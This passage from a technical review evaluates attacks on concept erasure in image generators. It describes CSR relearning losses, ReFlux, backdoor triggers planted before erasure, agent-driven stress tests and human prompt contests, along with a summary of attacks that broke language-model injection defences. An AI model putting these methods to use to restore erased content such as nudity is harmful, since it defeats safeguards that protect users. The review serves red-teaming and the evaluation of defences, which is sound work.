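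4. Train the erased model to move its own prediction for "church" toward a target built from those two, then repeat from step 2.

The target and the loss are

target = original ε(z) + η · [original ε(z, c) − original ε(z)]

loss = average of ‖erased ε(z, c) − target‖²

This is ESD's formula with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 2 without a prompt and 5 for "church", and ESD trained its copy to predict −1. With η = 1, CSR would train the copy to predict 5 again. Tae and colleagues use η = 3, which gives a target of 2 + 3 × 3 = 11, well above both of the original model's predictions.

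On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSR updates every weight in the denoiser and takes 500 steps, or about 2.4 minutes on one GPU. FLUX predicts a velocity, roughly the direction from the picture to the noise, so CSR applies the same formula to the velocity. On FLUX, it updates only a set of attention weights, 21.1% of the denoiser, and takes 200 steps, or about five minutes. One run covers every prompt for the concept, whereas a prompt search has to start again for each prompt.

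CSR needs the model's weights from before and after erasure, but no knowledge of the erasure method. It is a generic optimised attack by the usual definition.

Tae and colleagues tested six erasure methods on each generator. For nudity, CSR raised the average success rate from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX and from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion. It also worked on everyday things such as cats and cars. ESD erased these from Stable Diffusion one at a time, and CSR then raised the share of images in which a CLIP-based judge detected them from 1% to 56%.

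The FLUX figure overstates how badly erasure failed. The original FLUX produced nudity for 19.65% of the same test images, and the attacked models did so about two and a half times as often, so CSR was amplifying the concept as well as restoring it. When Tae and colleagues set η to 1 for ESD on FLUX, which made the target the original model's prediction, the success rate was 10.88% instead of 38.25%.

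On Stable Diffusion, the original model scored 52.28%, so the attack recovered most of the lost ability without exceeding it. η still made a large difference. With ESD, success was 17.89% at η = 1 and 32.98% at η = 3. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Who would need this attack?

An attacker who can run CSR already has the original checkpoint, which can draw churches. They could simply prompt it with "church", which takes no training. For nudity on Stable Diffusion, prompting the original model gives better results than the average attacked model does. An attacker who wanted amplification could train the original model directly.

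CSR is a real threat when the erased model has something the original lacks. Suppose a company takes a public generator, trains it to draw much better buildings, erases one architect's style and releases the result. The public original still has the style but not the improvements, and CSR might give an attacker both. Tae and colleagues say their threat model covers erased variants of public models whose original checkpoint remains available, which includes this case.

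CSR needs the unerased model, so it can't run if a developer erases the concept before the first release and keeps the original private. The attacker has to find pictures of churches elsewhere and fine-tune on those. Erasure is most useful in this case, because attackers can't use an unerased copy instead, but a test that depends on such a copy doesn't show whether the erasure would hold.

CSR is a useful diagnostic even when nobody would use it as an attack, because it shows roughly how much training an erased model needs before it draws the concept again. Quick recovery is a bad sign for a claim of permanent removal. But the original model supplies the target at every step, so a model that had never learned churches might also pick them up quickly, and Tae and colleagues don't test such a model.

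Replacing the 40 pictures of the concept with landscapes, while keeping the rest of the formula the same, reduced the attack's success against ESD from 32.98% to 10.53% on Stable Diffusion and from 38.25% to 2.81% on FLUX. The training therefore depends heavily on latents that already contain the concept. This helps explain how the attack works, but it doesn't show whether the model is relearning the concept or learning it for the first time.

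### Rebuilding attacks for FLUX

Most attacks in the erasure literature target Stable Diffusion. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried them on FLUX, a rectified-flow transformer. FLUX learns a fairly direct path from noise to picture and uses a transformer to do the denoising. They found that some of the attacks rely on features FLUX doesn't have.

Ring-A-Bell searches for words close to a concept vector. This works on Stable Diffusion because its text encoder, CLIP, places related words near each other. FLUX relies mainly on another encoder, T5, whose embeddings depend much more on the whole sentence. When Jiang and colleagues built the vector for nudity, the nearest words in CLIP were all relevant, but the nearest in T5 included "matter", "taking" and "according".

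On FLUX with nudity erased by ESD, Ring-A-Bell succeeded less often than no attack (11.01% versus 21.10%), which is a clear sign that the attack was broken.

Jiang and colleagues then based ReFlux on how erasure changes FLUX. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers and processes text and picture together, but they could still see which parts of the picture responded to each word. The erasure methods they examined all reduced attention to the concept's name, so ReFlux fine-tunes the model to raise it again.

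Maximising that attention alone ruined the pictures. Attention weights are shares that add up to one, and a word's share can approach 100% only if its underlying score grows without limit. ReFlux therefore adds separate penalties for large attention values and for attention that concentrates too sharply. It also includes a term that pushes the prediction toward the concept, much as CSR does, and one that keeps the rest of the picture stable.

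The attacker must be able to change the erased weights, or at least load an add-on. ReFlux trains only 3.57 MB of parameters for 200 steps, and a file that small is easy to share. It raised the success rate on the ESD model from 21.10% to 86.24%. It also raised the rate on the original FLUX from 44.04% to 100%, so it amplifies the concept, as CSR does.

This supports rebuilding attacks for each architecture, though not always from scratch. A version of UnlearnDiffAtk adapted to FLUX reached 76.14% on the same ESD model. For everyday objects erased by EraseAnything, a method made for FLUX, it reached 92.8%, compared with 95.3% for ReFlux. The older attack was mainly slower, taking over 20 minutes per prompt.

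How well someone ports an attack can matter more than which attack they choose. When Tae and colleagues ran ReFlux against their own ESD model on FLUX, nudity rose only from 23.86% to 25.61%, even under a broad scoring rule that also counts bare bellies and armpits. Their version of UnlearnDiffAtk scored 16.84%, lower than using no attack at all. The two teams used different prompts and different copies of the erased model, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. Some of the other attacks in Tae and colleagues' comparison were probably not working properly, so CSR's first place there is weak evidence that it is the strongest attack, though its gains over no attack don't depend on how well the others worked.

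### Backdoors planted before erasure

An attacker can also act before the developer erases anything. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor, a hidden link between a meaningless trigger and a concept that someone is likely to erase later. A well-meaning third party then erases the concept from the poisoned model. If the link survives, anyone who knows the trigger can still generate the concept.

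Their strongest version trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for the trigger matches the original model's prediction for, say, "bird":

loss = average of ‖original ε(z, "bird") − poisoned ε(z, trigger)‖²

Further terms keep the model's behaviour on other prompts the same. The attacker needs the weights and has to get people to use the poisoned copy. A weaker attacker can publish pictures of birds with the trigger in their captions and hope that a developer collects them. Braun and colleagues simulated this by mislabelling 1% of the pictures in a long fine-tuning run.

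The tests covered ten object classes and six erasure methods, three of which search for leftover traces of the concept. The trigger from the strongest version of the attack produced the erased object in 71.6% of images on average. With RECE, the trigger produced it in 94.4% of images, and the object's name in only 11.7%. The judge had to choose among ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. With poisoned captions alone, the rate for RECE was 92.7%.

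RECE missed a link that the attacker had created, so these results don't show that RECE fails on a clean model. In a separate test with celebrities, the trigger never produced the erased person in clean models. The threat applies when a developer starts from weights or data that an outsider could have altered.

Planted links are also a good test of an erasure method, as Braun and colleagues suggest, because the tester knows what the method should have removed. A backdoor in the cross-attention layers survived Unified Concept Editing 92.0% of the time. RECE, which edits the same layers but also searches for remaining links, reduced the rate to 6.3%. The search did almost nothing against the version that spread the link across the whole denoiser.

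### The cost of relearning

Pham and colleagues had a good reason to exclude attacks that train the model on the erased concept from their threat model. Such training works even on a model retrained from scratch without the concept, so a test that counts its success as a failure of erasure would fail every model.

But the amount of training still carries information. If an erased model relearns churches after a few minutes and a model that never knew them needs a day, the erased model had a head start. The natural measure is

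relative relearning cost = steps the erased model needs ÷ steps a model that never learned the concept needs

where both models train until they produce churches at some agreed rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model retrained without churches needs 400 steps to draw them 60% of the time. An erased model that gets there in 50 steps has a relative cost of 0.125, which would be strong evidence that it had kept a good deal. One that needs 380 steps has a relative cost of 0.95 and is behaving much like a model that never learned the concept.

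Tae and colleagues report only the erased model's half of this comparison. Against ESD on Stable Diffusion, CSR's success rate was 11.93% after 125 steps, 21.75% after 250, 27.02% after 375 and 32.98% after 500, and was still rising when they stopped. We can't tell whether that is fast without the same curve for a model that never learned the concept. CSR also may not be the best attack for this purpose, since its teacher could help both models so much that the difference between them shrinks. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of photographs would be more likely to reveal the erased model's remaining knowledge.

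Testers could start with pairs of small models, like Pham and colleagues' digit models, which take little compute to train. Both models should train on the same pictures, and testers should tune the training separately for each, as an attacker would. Testers should also check for general damage, because a model that draws everything badly may be slow to relearn churches only because it is slow to learn anything. Teaching both models an object that neither has seen would reveal this.

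Easy relearning is also stronger evidence that a concept remains than difficult relearning is that it's gone, because developers can make a model resist training without removing the concept. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a hardening step of about six minutes after erasure with ESD, Unified Concept Editing or Receler. It restricts weight updates to directions that don't interfere with the concepts the model should keep. They say this ensures that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but in their tests it stopped styles from returning and only delayed the return of objects. Those tests used fine-tuning on data other than the erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that neither SHACE nor existing erasure methods that edit weights can generally guarantee resistance to someone who trains directly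 on the erased concept.

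## Failures found by language-model agents and human testers

Most people who use an image generator type a sentence, look at the picture and try again with different words. Testers can search for failures the same way, without retraining the model or computing gradients, so they can test even a hosted service that accepts only text. They may find failures that ordinary users would run into, whereas gradient-based prompt search often produces strings of tokens that nobody would type.

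### Everyday phrases from a fixed list

The simplest version of this testing involves no search. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, which contains 5,056 plain prompts. The prompts cover 79 everyday objects from COCO, described by size, colour and material. For each attribute, a prompt either uses one of three values or leaves the attribute out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object.

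Researchers erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with six methods, including ESD, Unified Concept Editing and AdvUnlearn, and generated four pictures per prompt. After erasing "car", for example, they asked for a red car or a small wooden car. The erased object appeared in 23% to 35% of pictures, depending on the method and the judge, compared with about 92% for the original model. Prompts whose meaning was further from the erased name produced the object more often. In one example, none of the six edited models drew a bird when asked for "a bird", but all of them did when asked for a red bird.

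General damage probably accounts for part of the drop, since accuracy on concepts the methods should have preserved also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 68%.

Erasing a broad category worked much worse. After erasing "vehicle", Saha and colleagues asked for cars, buses and other vehicles by name. A classifier found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures, compared with 96% before erasure. For seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. Even AdvUnlearn's model produced vehicles 93% of the time, perhaps because the search used in its training always kept the erased word in the prompt.

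Anyone who wants a picture of a vehicle would naturally type "car", so these prompts are hardly an attack. Saha and colleagues reduced the problem by erasing an object's variants one after another, which worked better than erasing them all at once. But a developer who does this has trained on the test, so a low SEE score would be weak evidence about other phrases.

### Agents that design their own tests

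Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, replaced the fixed list with STACE, a group of language-model agents that invent tests and learn from the results. To test whether a model can still draw Mickey Mouse, STACE works like this:

1. One agent turns the request into a specification that names the concept, the model and, if known, the erasure method.
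2. A second agent proposes a test. It draws on earlier rounds and on summaries of research papers, which another agent helps it find.
3. A critic scores the proposal for novelty, feasibility and detail, and the second agent revises it. By default they do this twice.
4. A coding agent writes and runs a program that carries out the test and generates ten pictures. If the program crashes, the agent tries to repair it.
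5. A vision-language model judges whether Mickey Mouse is in each picture, and STACE accepts a detection only at 80% confidence or more. For nudity, it also uses NudeNet.
6. Another agent summarises what happened for the next round.

Ten rounds produce 100 pictures per concept, and a final agent writes a report that people can read.

STACE's tests start as written ideas, but they can go beyond the prompts a website user could type. STACE has the erased model's weights, and its coding agent's instructions allow gradient-based attacks and changes to embeddings. It could also design an adaptive attack, because it can look up how an erasure method works and see how the model responds. The results don't separate adaptive attacks from generic ones.

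*Whispers in the Noise* (2026) described a multi-agent attack before STACE, which Xue and colleagues call the first multi-agent framework for stress-testing erasure. One of the attack's agents prepares 100 descriptions of substitute objects that share the erased concept's shape, along with its usual colours, textures and settings. The model first draws the substitute, and the attack brings back the erased concept later in denoising.

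STACE has two main success measures:

test success rate = tests with at least one flagged picture ÷ all tests

image success rate = flagged pictures ÷ all pictures

If three of ten tests each produce two flagged pictures out of ten and the other seven produce none, the test success rate is 30% and the image success rate is 6%. Xue and colleagues also record how many rounds STACE takes to find its first failure, how often its programs run, and how much each test differs from the papers in its library.

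### How many more failures STACE finds

Xue and colleagues compared STACE with five other tests on ten concepts in four categories: objects, styles, fictional characters and explicit content. They used ESD to erase each concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and every test produced 100 pictures per concept. The table gives image success rates. For each concept, the column for the best other test shows the highest rate among the five.

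| Erased concept | Prompts written by GPT-5 | Ring-A-Bell | Best other test | STACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 56% | 76% | 95% | 80% |
| Bird | 8% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Dog | 52% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Andy Warhol's style | 1% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Pablo Picasso's style | 0% | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 56% | 57% | 90% |
| Mickey Mouse | 0% | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| Superman | 0% | 2% | 12% | 17% |
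| Nudity | 7% | 84% | 84% | 67% |
| Violence | 2% | 54% | 69% | 20% |
| Average | 12.6% | 48.9% | 55.4% | 51.1% |

The paper reports that STACE found 4.3% more failures than the strongest baseline. It gives Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9%, but the ten results average 48.9%. That leaves a gap of 2.2 percentage points between the two methods, which is 4.3% of STACE's score. Even if all 1,000 pictures per method were independent, this gap would be about one standard error, so these results don't establish that STACE finds more failures overall than Ring-A-Bell.

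The results show that STACE finds different failures from the other five tests. It beat all of them on the three styles and both fictional characters, but did much worse than the best of them on dogs and violence. Picking the best existing test for each concept gives an average of 55.4%, which is higher than STACE's, but takes five times as many pictures. Adding STACE to that selection raises the average to 62.2%, so STACE is more useful as an addition to the existing tests than as a replacement.

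The test success rate across erasure methods ranged from 34% for MACE to 68% for ESD and SPM, with Unified Concept Editing, EAP and SalUn in between. Training ESD for longer helped, lowering the rate from 69% after 100 epochs to 68% after 200 and 39% after 500.

Some of that apparent robustness may come from test programs that failed to run, since a program that doesn't run can't reveal a failure and its test counts in the erasure method's favour. The programs testing STACE ran successfully in 92% of rounds at 200 epochs but 71% at 500, and those testing MACE ran successfully in 73%.

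STACE found no failures for Superman under MACE, or for either fictional character under Unified Concept Editing. This is weak evidence that the concepts were removed, because Pham and colleagues had used learned tokens to generate celebrities erased with Unified Concept Editing.

The method's main attraction is its low price. Xue and colleagues estimate that a round costs about 8 cents and a successful test about 19 cents. Another set of language models cost 49 cents per successful test and did no better.

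### What counts as a success

A test succeeds if the judge flags any of its ten pictures, so a low error rate per picture becomes a much higher one per test. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of pictures, a useless test still has an 18% chance of success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). At 5%, the chance is 40%. Ordinary prompts should therefore get ten tries too, and the tests need a negative control.

STACE can't run a negative control by itself because its instructions forbid tests from loading or comparing against any other model. This rule helps keep pictures from an unerased model out of the results. But STACE saves its programs, so testers could later rerun the successful ones on a control model.

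The results also vary a lot between runs. For Picasso's style, the default setup had a test success rate of 40% (four of ten tests) in the main experiment and 10% (one of ten) in a separate one. For Van Gogh's style, the paper reports a 90% image success rate but a 70% test success rate. These rates can't both come from the same run, because a 70% test success rate means three tests had no flagged pictures, which leaves at most 70 flagged pictures out of 100.

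This makes it hard to tell which parts of STACE matter. The test success rate was 63% without the critic, 68% with two rounds of criticism and 62% with three. These differences are too small to show that the critic helps.

The research library probably steers STACE toward known ideas. Its papers come from a survey of attacks on generative models, and its default starting idea comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, whose method is also one of the five baselines. The critic rewards novelty, but STACE measures novelty only against the library:

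novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any paper summary

An old attack that is missing from the library can therefore count as new. In tests of the critic, novelty scores averaged about 0.5. Close paraphrases of a paper usually scored below 0.4 and unrelated ideas above 0.9, so a typical test was probably a variation on published work. The critic also gives lower scores to ideas that a simple coding agent would struggle to implement.

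Known ideas can still work, as they did against the thirteen classifier defences. The bias matters more when STACE finds nothing, because the model may still be vulnerable to something outside the library.

### People against programs

Research on language models has compared automated search with people more directly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop a model from producing forbidden content or obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads. The defences included rewording the model's instructions, training it on known attacks, adding filters, and using a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

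Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence and gave them large budgets. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attacks sometimes exploited the scoring instead of beating the defence.

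More than 500 people then competed in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one succeeded in every scenario. The language-model search succeeded in 69% of a set of 29 scenarios that both it and people had attempted.

That comparison favours people, because many people tried each scenario while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A large group is therefore a much stronger attacker than a typical member.

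Most attempts failed, and for one combination of model and defence, only 0.4% of submissions worked. An average over all submissions would make that defence look nearly perfect, even though an attacker needs only one success.

The percentages don't carry over to image generators, where human testers may have less of an advantage because learned tokens have worked well against many erased generators. Nasr and colleagues consider the gradient attacks on language models unreliable by comparison. Human testers would be most useful against services that accept only text, where learned tokens can't be used.

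### Human testers for erased models

Erasure researchers often recruit people, usually to judge images. Tae and colleagues had 20 volunteers rate how clearly an attack had brought a concept back, and Jiang and colleagues also had 20 judges. For *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025), a study of how erasure damages other concepts, 11 people compared images from before and after erasure. None of these researchers asked participants to attack the model.

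Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) seem to have come closest to a human attack test in *Moderator*. Their system edits the weights of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, by subtracting the changes that training on unwanted content would cause. They asked 32 people to write prompts for harmless targets, such as a cat or Mickey Mouse, and allowed 15 attempts per task. Participants earned $1, plus another $1 for getting past the edit, and did not know what the edit was meant to block.

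All participants also tried the original model and quickly succeeded, which shows that the tasks were possible. On the edited model, 65% of participants failed, and the rest needed 8.3 times more attempts. Some succeeded by asking for a similar animal or other characters from the same studio, and others by describing the scene in detail. Wang and colleagues give examples of successful workarounds for four of the six scenarios.

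The 65% figure is for individuals, and about eleven people tried each scenario. If each person had an independent 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.65¹¹, or about 99%. The real chance is probably lower for the harder targets, but once one person finds a prompt that works, anyone can copy it.

No erasure paper appears to have used human attackers on the scale of the language-model contest. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) shows how someone could do it, using a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt on generators that had not undergone concept erasure, and 88 submitted their finds. The website saved every attempt, and five trained raters checked each submission. The round produced more than 10,000 prompt-picture pairs.

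Researchers could put an erased model behind the same kind of website. Some contestants named something that looks like the forbidden content, and an edit aimed at a concept's name may not work on such prompts. The saved attempts would also show how many tries people needed before their first success. A company would learn more about its users from that count than from the number of gradient steps in an automated attack.

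Tests that use detailed descriptions need a negative control, meaning a model that never learned the concept. A tester might get an erased model to draw a church by describing its tower, windows and cross without using the word, but a model that never learned about churches might draw the same building from that description. The picture is a failure either way for a service that promises not to draw churches, but without the control it is weak evidence that the concept was not removed.

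## One erased model with several attack success rates

Two tests of the same erased model can give very different results even when they use the same attack. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against a prompt search. When it is used to erase nudity, for example, three papers report UnlearnDiffAtk success rates of 21.13%, 3.40% and 14.2%. With no attack, the rate is 1.05% in one paper and 38.4% in another. Someone could cite these numbers selectively to argue either that AdvUnlearn nearly solves the problem or that it barely works.

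### Where the numbers come from

AdvUnlearn's developers reported the 21.13% attack success rate, using the attack's default settings. *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reprints the figure and describes the test set as 142 I2P prompts with a NudeNet score above 0.75, so the attack succeeded on 30 prompts.

The 3.40% and 1.05% come from Srivatsan and colleagues' tests on 95 I2P prompts. One success in 95 is 1.05%, but no whole number of successes in 95 gives 3.40%. Three successes in 88 would give 3.40% if the table truncates instead of rounding, as it does in some other entries. In the same column, MACE's 41.93% fits 39 successes in 93. Srivatsan and colleagues may therefore have scored some methods on fewer prompts than others.

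Beerens and colleagues measured the 38.4% and 14.2% rates on weights that AdvUnlearn's developers released. Li and colleagues, who introduced IVO, report a third no-attack rate, 17%.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Pictures per prompt | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn's developers | 142 from I2P | NudeNet | One, with the prompt's own seed | – | 21.13% |
| Srivatsan and colleagues | 95 from I2P | NudeNet | Untraced | 1.05% | 3.40% |
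| Beerens and colleagues | A direct request, or 50 searched prompts | Diffusion classifier | Ten per searched prompt | 38.4% | 14.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 200 written by ChatGPT | NudeNet, with a broad list of body parts | One | 17.0% | – |

The gap between 1.05% and 38.4% seems to come mostly from differences between the tests, because ESD's no-attack rate rises similarly, from 3.15% to 49.2%. Beerens and colleagues used a request that names the concept, which most I2P prompts don't do, and a judge that works differently. Nobody has run both judges on the same pictures, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

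The 14.2% rate is lower than the same paper's no-attack rate, so it reflects a failed search. Its closeness to 21.13% is a coincidence. Beerens and colleagues gave each attack 64 tokens to optimise. Even their own, better search, RECORD, did worse with longer prompts, succeeding 51.6% of the time with 32 tokens but 39.2% with 64.

The gap between 21.13% and 3.40% is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to be chance. A milder test probably explains part of it, since ESD's score also falls, from 73.24% to 43.15%. But AdvUnlearn's score falls proportionally much more, perhaps because Srivatsan and colleagues tested a different copy of the model.

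Copies of AdvUnlearn can differ a lot in attack success rate. In the developers' experiments, changing the weight on preserving image quality moved UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Taking the harmless training prompts from another dataset raised it from 21.13% to 45.07%. Any of these models could appear in a table as "AdvUnlearn". The detection threshold, seeds and copy behind the 3.40% have not been traced, so the rest of the gap has no firm explanation.

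### Baselines copied from paper to paper

The 3.40% also appears in two 2026 papers. In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) include it in a table of nudity results and credit Srivatsan and colleagues for the baselines, so they copied it. Miksa and colleagues include the same AdvUnlearn row in their paper on BARRIER, but say only that they follow STEREO's setup.

They almost certainly copied it too. The two tables share seven models and five columns, and all 35 numbers match to the second decimal. Both tables also give ESD and Unified Concept Editing the same FID (14.49) and the same CLIP score (31.32). Methods this different are unlikely to tie on both measures, and Wójcik and colleagues give them different scores elsewhere, so the tie looks like an error that both papers copied. The papers also share an author, Przemysław Spurek.

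Copying baselines is common and often sensible, because it saves computation and avoids badly tuned reruns. Tu and colleagues, for example, say they took their AdvUnlearn figure from earlier work. But when researchers rerun only their own method, a change in seeds, detector settings or prompts can look like a difference between methods. Tu and colleagues report 8.47% for their method, which doesn't match a whole number of prompts out of 142 (12 would be 8.45%), so they may have used a different number of prompts from the AdvUnlearn test whose result they print beside it.

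Copies also add no evidence. Three papers that print 3.40% still amount to one measurement.

### What each judge counts

NudeNet detects exposed body parts and scores each detection. The tester chooses which parts count and how high the score must be. Wójcik and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for their counts over all of I2P. Li and colleagues used 0.45 and counted feet, bellies and armpits as nudity. The choice of parts matters for AdvUnlearn because the breakdown by Wójcik and colleagues lists 13 detections of feet, eight of armpits and only two of anything else.

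Q16, which Schramowski and colleagues used alongside NudeNet, judges whether a whole picture is inappropriate. It also covers subjects such as violence, so it can flag a picture that contains no nudity. Schramowski and colleagues estimated a false alarm rate of about 9% for the two together, which is one of the few measured error rates in this literature.

An ImageNet classifier picks the label that best fits a picture from a set of 1,000. It can be reliable for churches and nearly useless for other objects. In Pham and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognized cassette players in only 6.4% of the unerased model's pictures. ImageNet also has separate labels for cassettes and tape players, which may account for some of the misses.

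A score near zero after erasure therefore shows little when the class scored only 6.4% beforehand, and such a class needs a better judge. Attack results have the same problem. An attack that fully restored the model's ability to draw cassette players would score only about 6%, which a careless reader would take as strong resistance. For churches, the same rate would suggest that the attack had mostly failed.

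A zero-shot diffusion classifier labels pictures with the same calculation that UnlearnDiffAtk builds on, and needs no training for the concept being tested. It always assigns the best-matching label, even when the match is poor. Beerens and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and averaged over ten noise samples. For objects and styles, the classifier chose among 50 labels and an empty one for pictures that fit none of the others. For nudity, there were only four labels and the empty one, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time instead of about 2%.

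The judge found nudity in 87.6% of the unerased model's pictures. The other 12.4% may contain no nudity, or the judge may have missed it, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that can answer questions about pictures, whether each of five everyday objects was present. It found them in 99.3% of the original image generator's pictures, so it rarely misses these objects, but the test doesn't show how often it reports one that isn't there. Such false alarms matter more for erasure, because most of the pictures shouldn't contain the concept.

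People are still the best check on unusual pictures, but they are slow and can disagree, especially about style.

When testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let s be the share of real cases that the judge catches and f the share of clean pictures that it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge correctly flags 80% of churches and wrongly flags 2% of other pictures. If it flags 3% of an erased model's output, the true rate is about (3 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 1.3%. If it flags 2%, that is what we would expect from output with no churches. This correction works only if the judge's error rates on attack outputs match those on the pictures used to measure them, and they may not match when an attack produces strange images.

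### Pictures that fool the judge

An attack can also score well by fooling the judge. Even a search that never uses the judge's score can produce odd pictures that the judge mislabels. To guard against this, Li and colleagues limit how far a successful picture may stray from its prompt, as measured by CLIP score:

distance(picture, target prompt) ≤ limit

This condition would rule out a meaningless texture, but a picture can match most of a prompt without containing the concept. An empty desert might score fairly well for "a parachute over a desert". The condition works better alongside a second judge that checks for the parachute itself.

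Li and colleagues report the average CLIP score next to the attack success rate instead of discarding flagged pictures that score below a limit. On AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 25.65% of the time across six concepts, with an average CLIP score of 19.60. IVO succeeded 57.50% of the time, with an average of 27.29. UnlearnDiffAtk's many failures also lower its average, so the lower score doesn't show that its successes were false. The selection rule raises IVO's average, because it picks the flagged candidate with the highest CLIP score for each prompt.

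A judge can also count damage to the model as erasure. SAeUron, a method that removes selected features from the model's activations, had a perfect erasure score for all six concepts in the same study. But after SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style, the judge also detected no apples, cups, sofas, bicycles or dogs in pictures that should have contained them. The average CLIP score on everyday captions was 14.07, compared with 25.75 for the original model. Wójcik and colleagues report a score of 30.89 for SAeUron on their own test, close to the original model's 31.34, so the copy that Li and colleagues ran was probably faulty.

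### What zero successes can show

Wójcik and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 0.00% of the time against UnHype, their own method, on 95 prompts. The two decimals suggest more precision than 95 prompts can give. If the true success rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁹⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the usual one-sided bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/95) ≈ 3.1%

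With 142 prompts the bound would be 2.1%, and getting it below 1% would take 299 prompts without a success.

Small differences in such a table may also be due to chance. STEREO's 4.21% represents four successful attacks, compared with none for UnHype. If the two methods were equally good and the tests independent, all four successes would be against STEREO about 6% of the time.

The bound applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same population, with the same attack and judge, but an attacker can choose which prompt to use. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a large collection reliably produce churches. A random sample of 95 would miss all of them 38% of the time (0.99⁹⁵). An attacker who finds one can reuse it and succeed every time.

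More pictures don't always mean more information either. Beerens and colleagues scored 500 pictures per attack, but these came from only 50 prompts. Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between them, 500 pictures are worth about

500 / [1 + (10 − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, an invented value, that is 91, and the standard error on the 14.2% grows from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

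### Several seeds per prompt

Suppose a tester has 100 prompts and generates ten pictures from each, using different seeds. Ten of the prompts always produce a church, and the other 90 do so 5% of the time. The same pictures can then give three quite different scores:

| Rule for counting | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Share of all pictures with a church | 14.5% |
| Share of prompts with at least one church | 46.1% |
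| Share of prompts with a church every time | 10.0% |

The first rule estimates what happens when a user generates one picture. The second suits an attacker who can keep trying, and the third identifies prompts that work reliably. All three are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their success rates shouldn't be compared in the same table.

IVO's scores follow the second rule, with unusually many tries. For each prompt, Li and colleagues start from five reference pictures. From each picture, they generate one image before optimisation and one after each of five updates. The attack succeeds if the judge flags any of these 30 images. Five of the 30 come from latents that the search hasn't yet changed, so some successes may not be due to the optimisation.

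The no-attack test uses one picture per prompt, and for AdvUnlearn the erased concept appeared in 6.5% of pictures on average across the six concepts. At that rate, 30 independent tries would succeed at least once 87% of the time, well above IVO's 57.50%. The real figure for 30 tries without an attack is probably much lower, because some prompts almost never work, but without measuring it we can't tell how much of IVO's success comes from having more tries.

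Seeds also affect which prompts enter the test. Li and colleagues kept a prompt only if the judge found the concept in all five pictures that the original model generated from it. When the same model generated new pictures from the selected prompts, the judge found the concept in only 75% of them for nudity and 68% for the tench. A prompt that works 75% of the time has a 24% chance of passing the screening (0.75⁵), so many unreliable prompts get through. AdvUnlearn's 17% on the nudity prompts should therefore be compared with 75%, not 100%.

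## What an attack suite must include before removal is claimed

In most of the cases so far, someone tested a defence with inputs that had little to do with how it worked, and the defence did much worse on a better-targeted test. In a few cases, the flaw was in the attack instead.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Claim | Original test | What broke it or cast doubt on it | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
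| k-Winners-Take-All, a classifier defence | 50.0% accuracy under attack | PGD with 20 to 40 steps | An attack that smoothed over the gradient's jumps left 0.16% | Study the defence, then design the attack |
| ESD | Nobody can circumvent it, even with the weights | Prompts that name or imply the concept | Learned tokens brought objects back in 60.1% of images | Search on the erased model itself |
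| AdvUnlearn | Robust erasure | Prompt search (3.40% success on nudity) | Learned embeddings (66.31%) | Test inputs that training didn't cover |
| STEREO | Robust erasure, including against learned embeddings | Prompt search and learned embeddings (4.21% each) | A ten-step head start from the original model (21.2%) | A model can pass one test and fail another |
| DSS | Very little gets through | Replayed prompts (2.5%) | An attack by its own developers (25.5%) | Attack each part of the defence |
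| ESD with guns erased | The weights are safe to share | Ordinary prompts (2%) | Training on photographs of a dog (24%) | Fine-tune released weights, then test again |
| TINA, an attack | STEREO kept Van Gogh's style | Redrawing chosen pictures (44%) | An untrained network did better (60%) | Give every attack a negative control |
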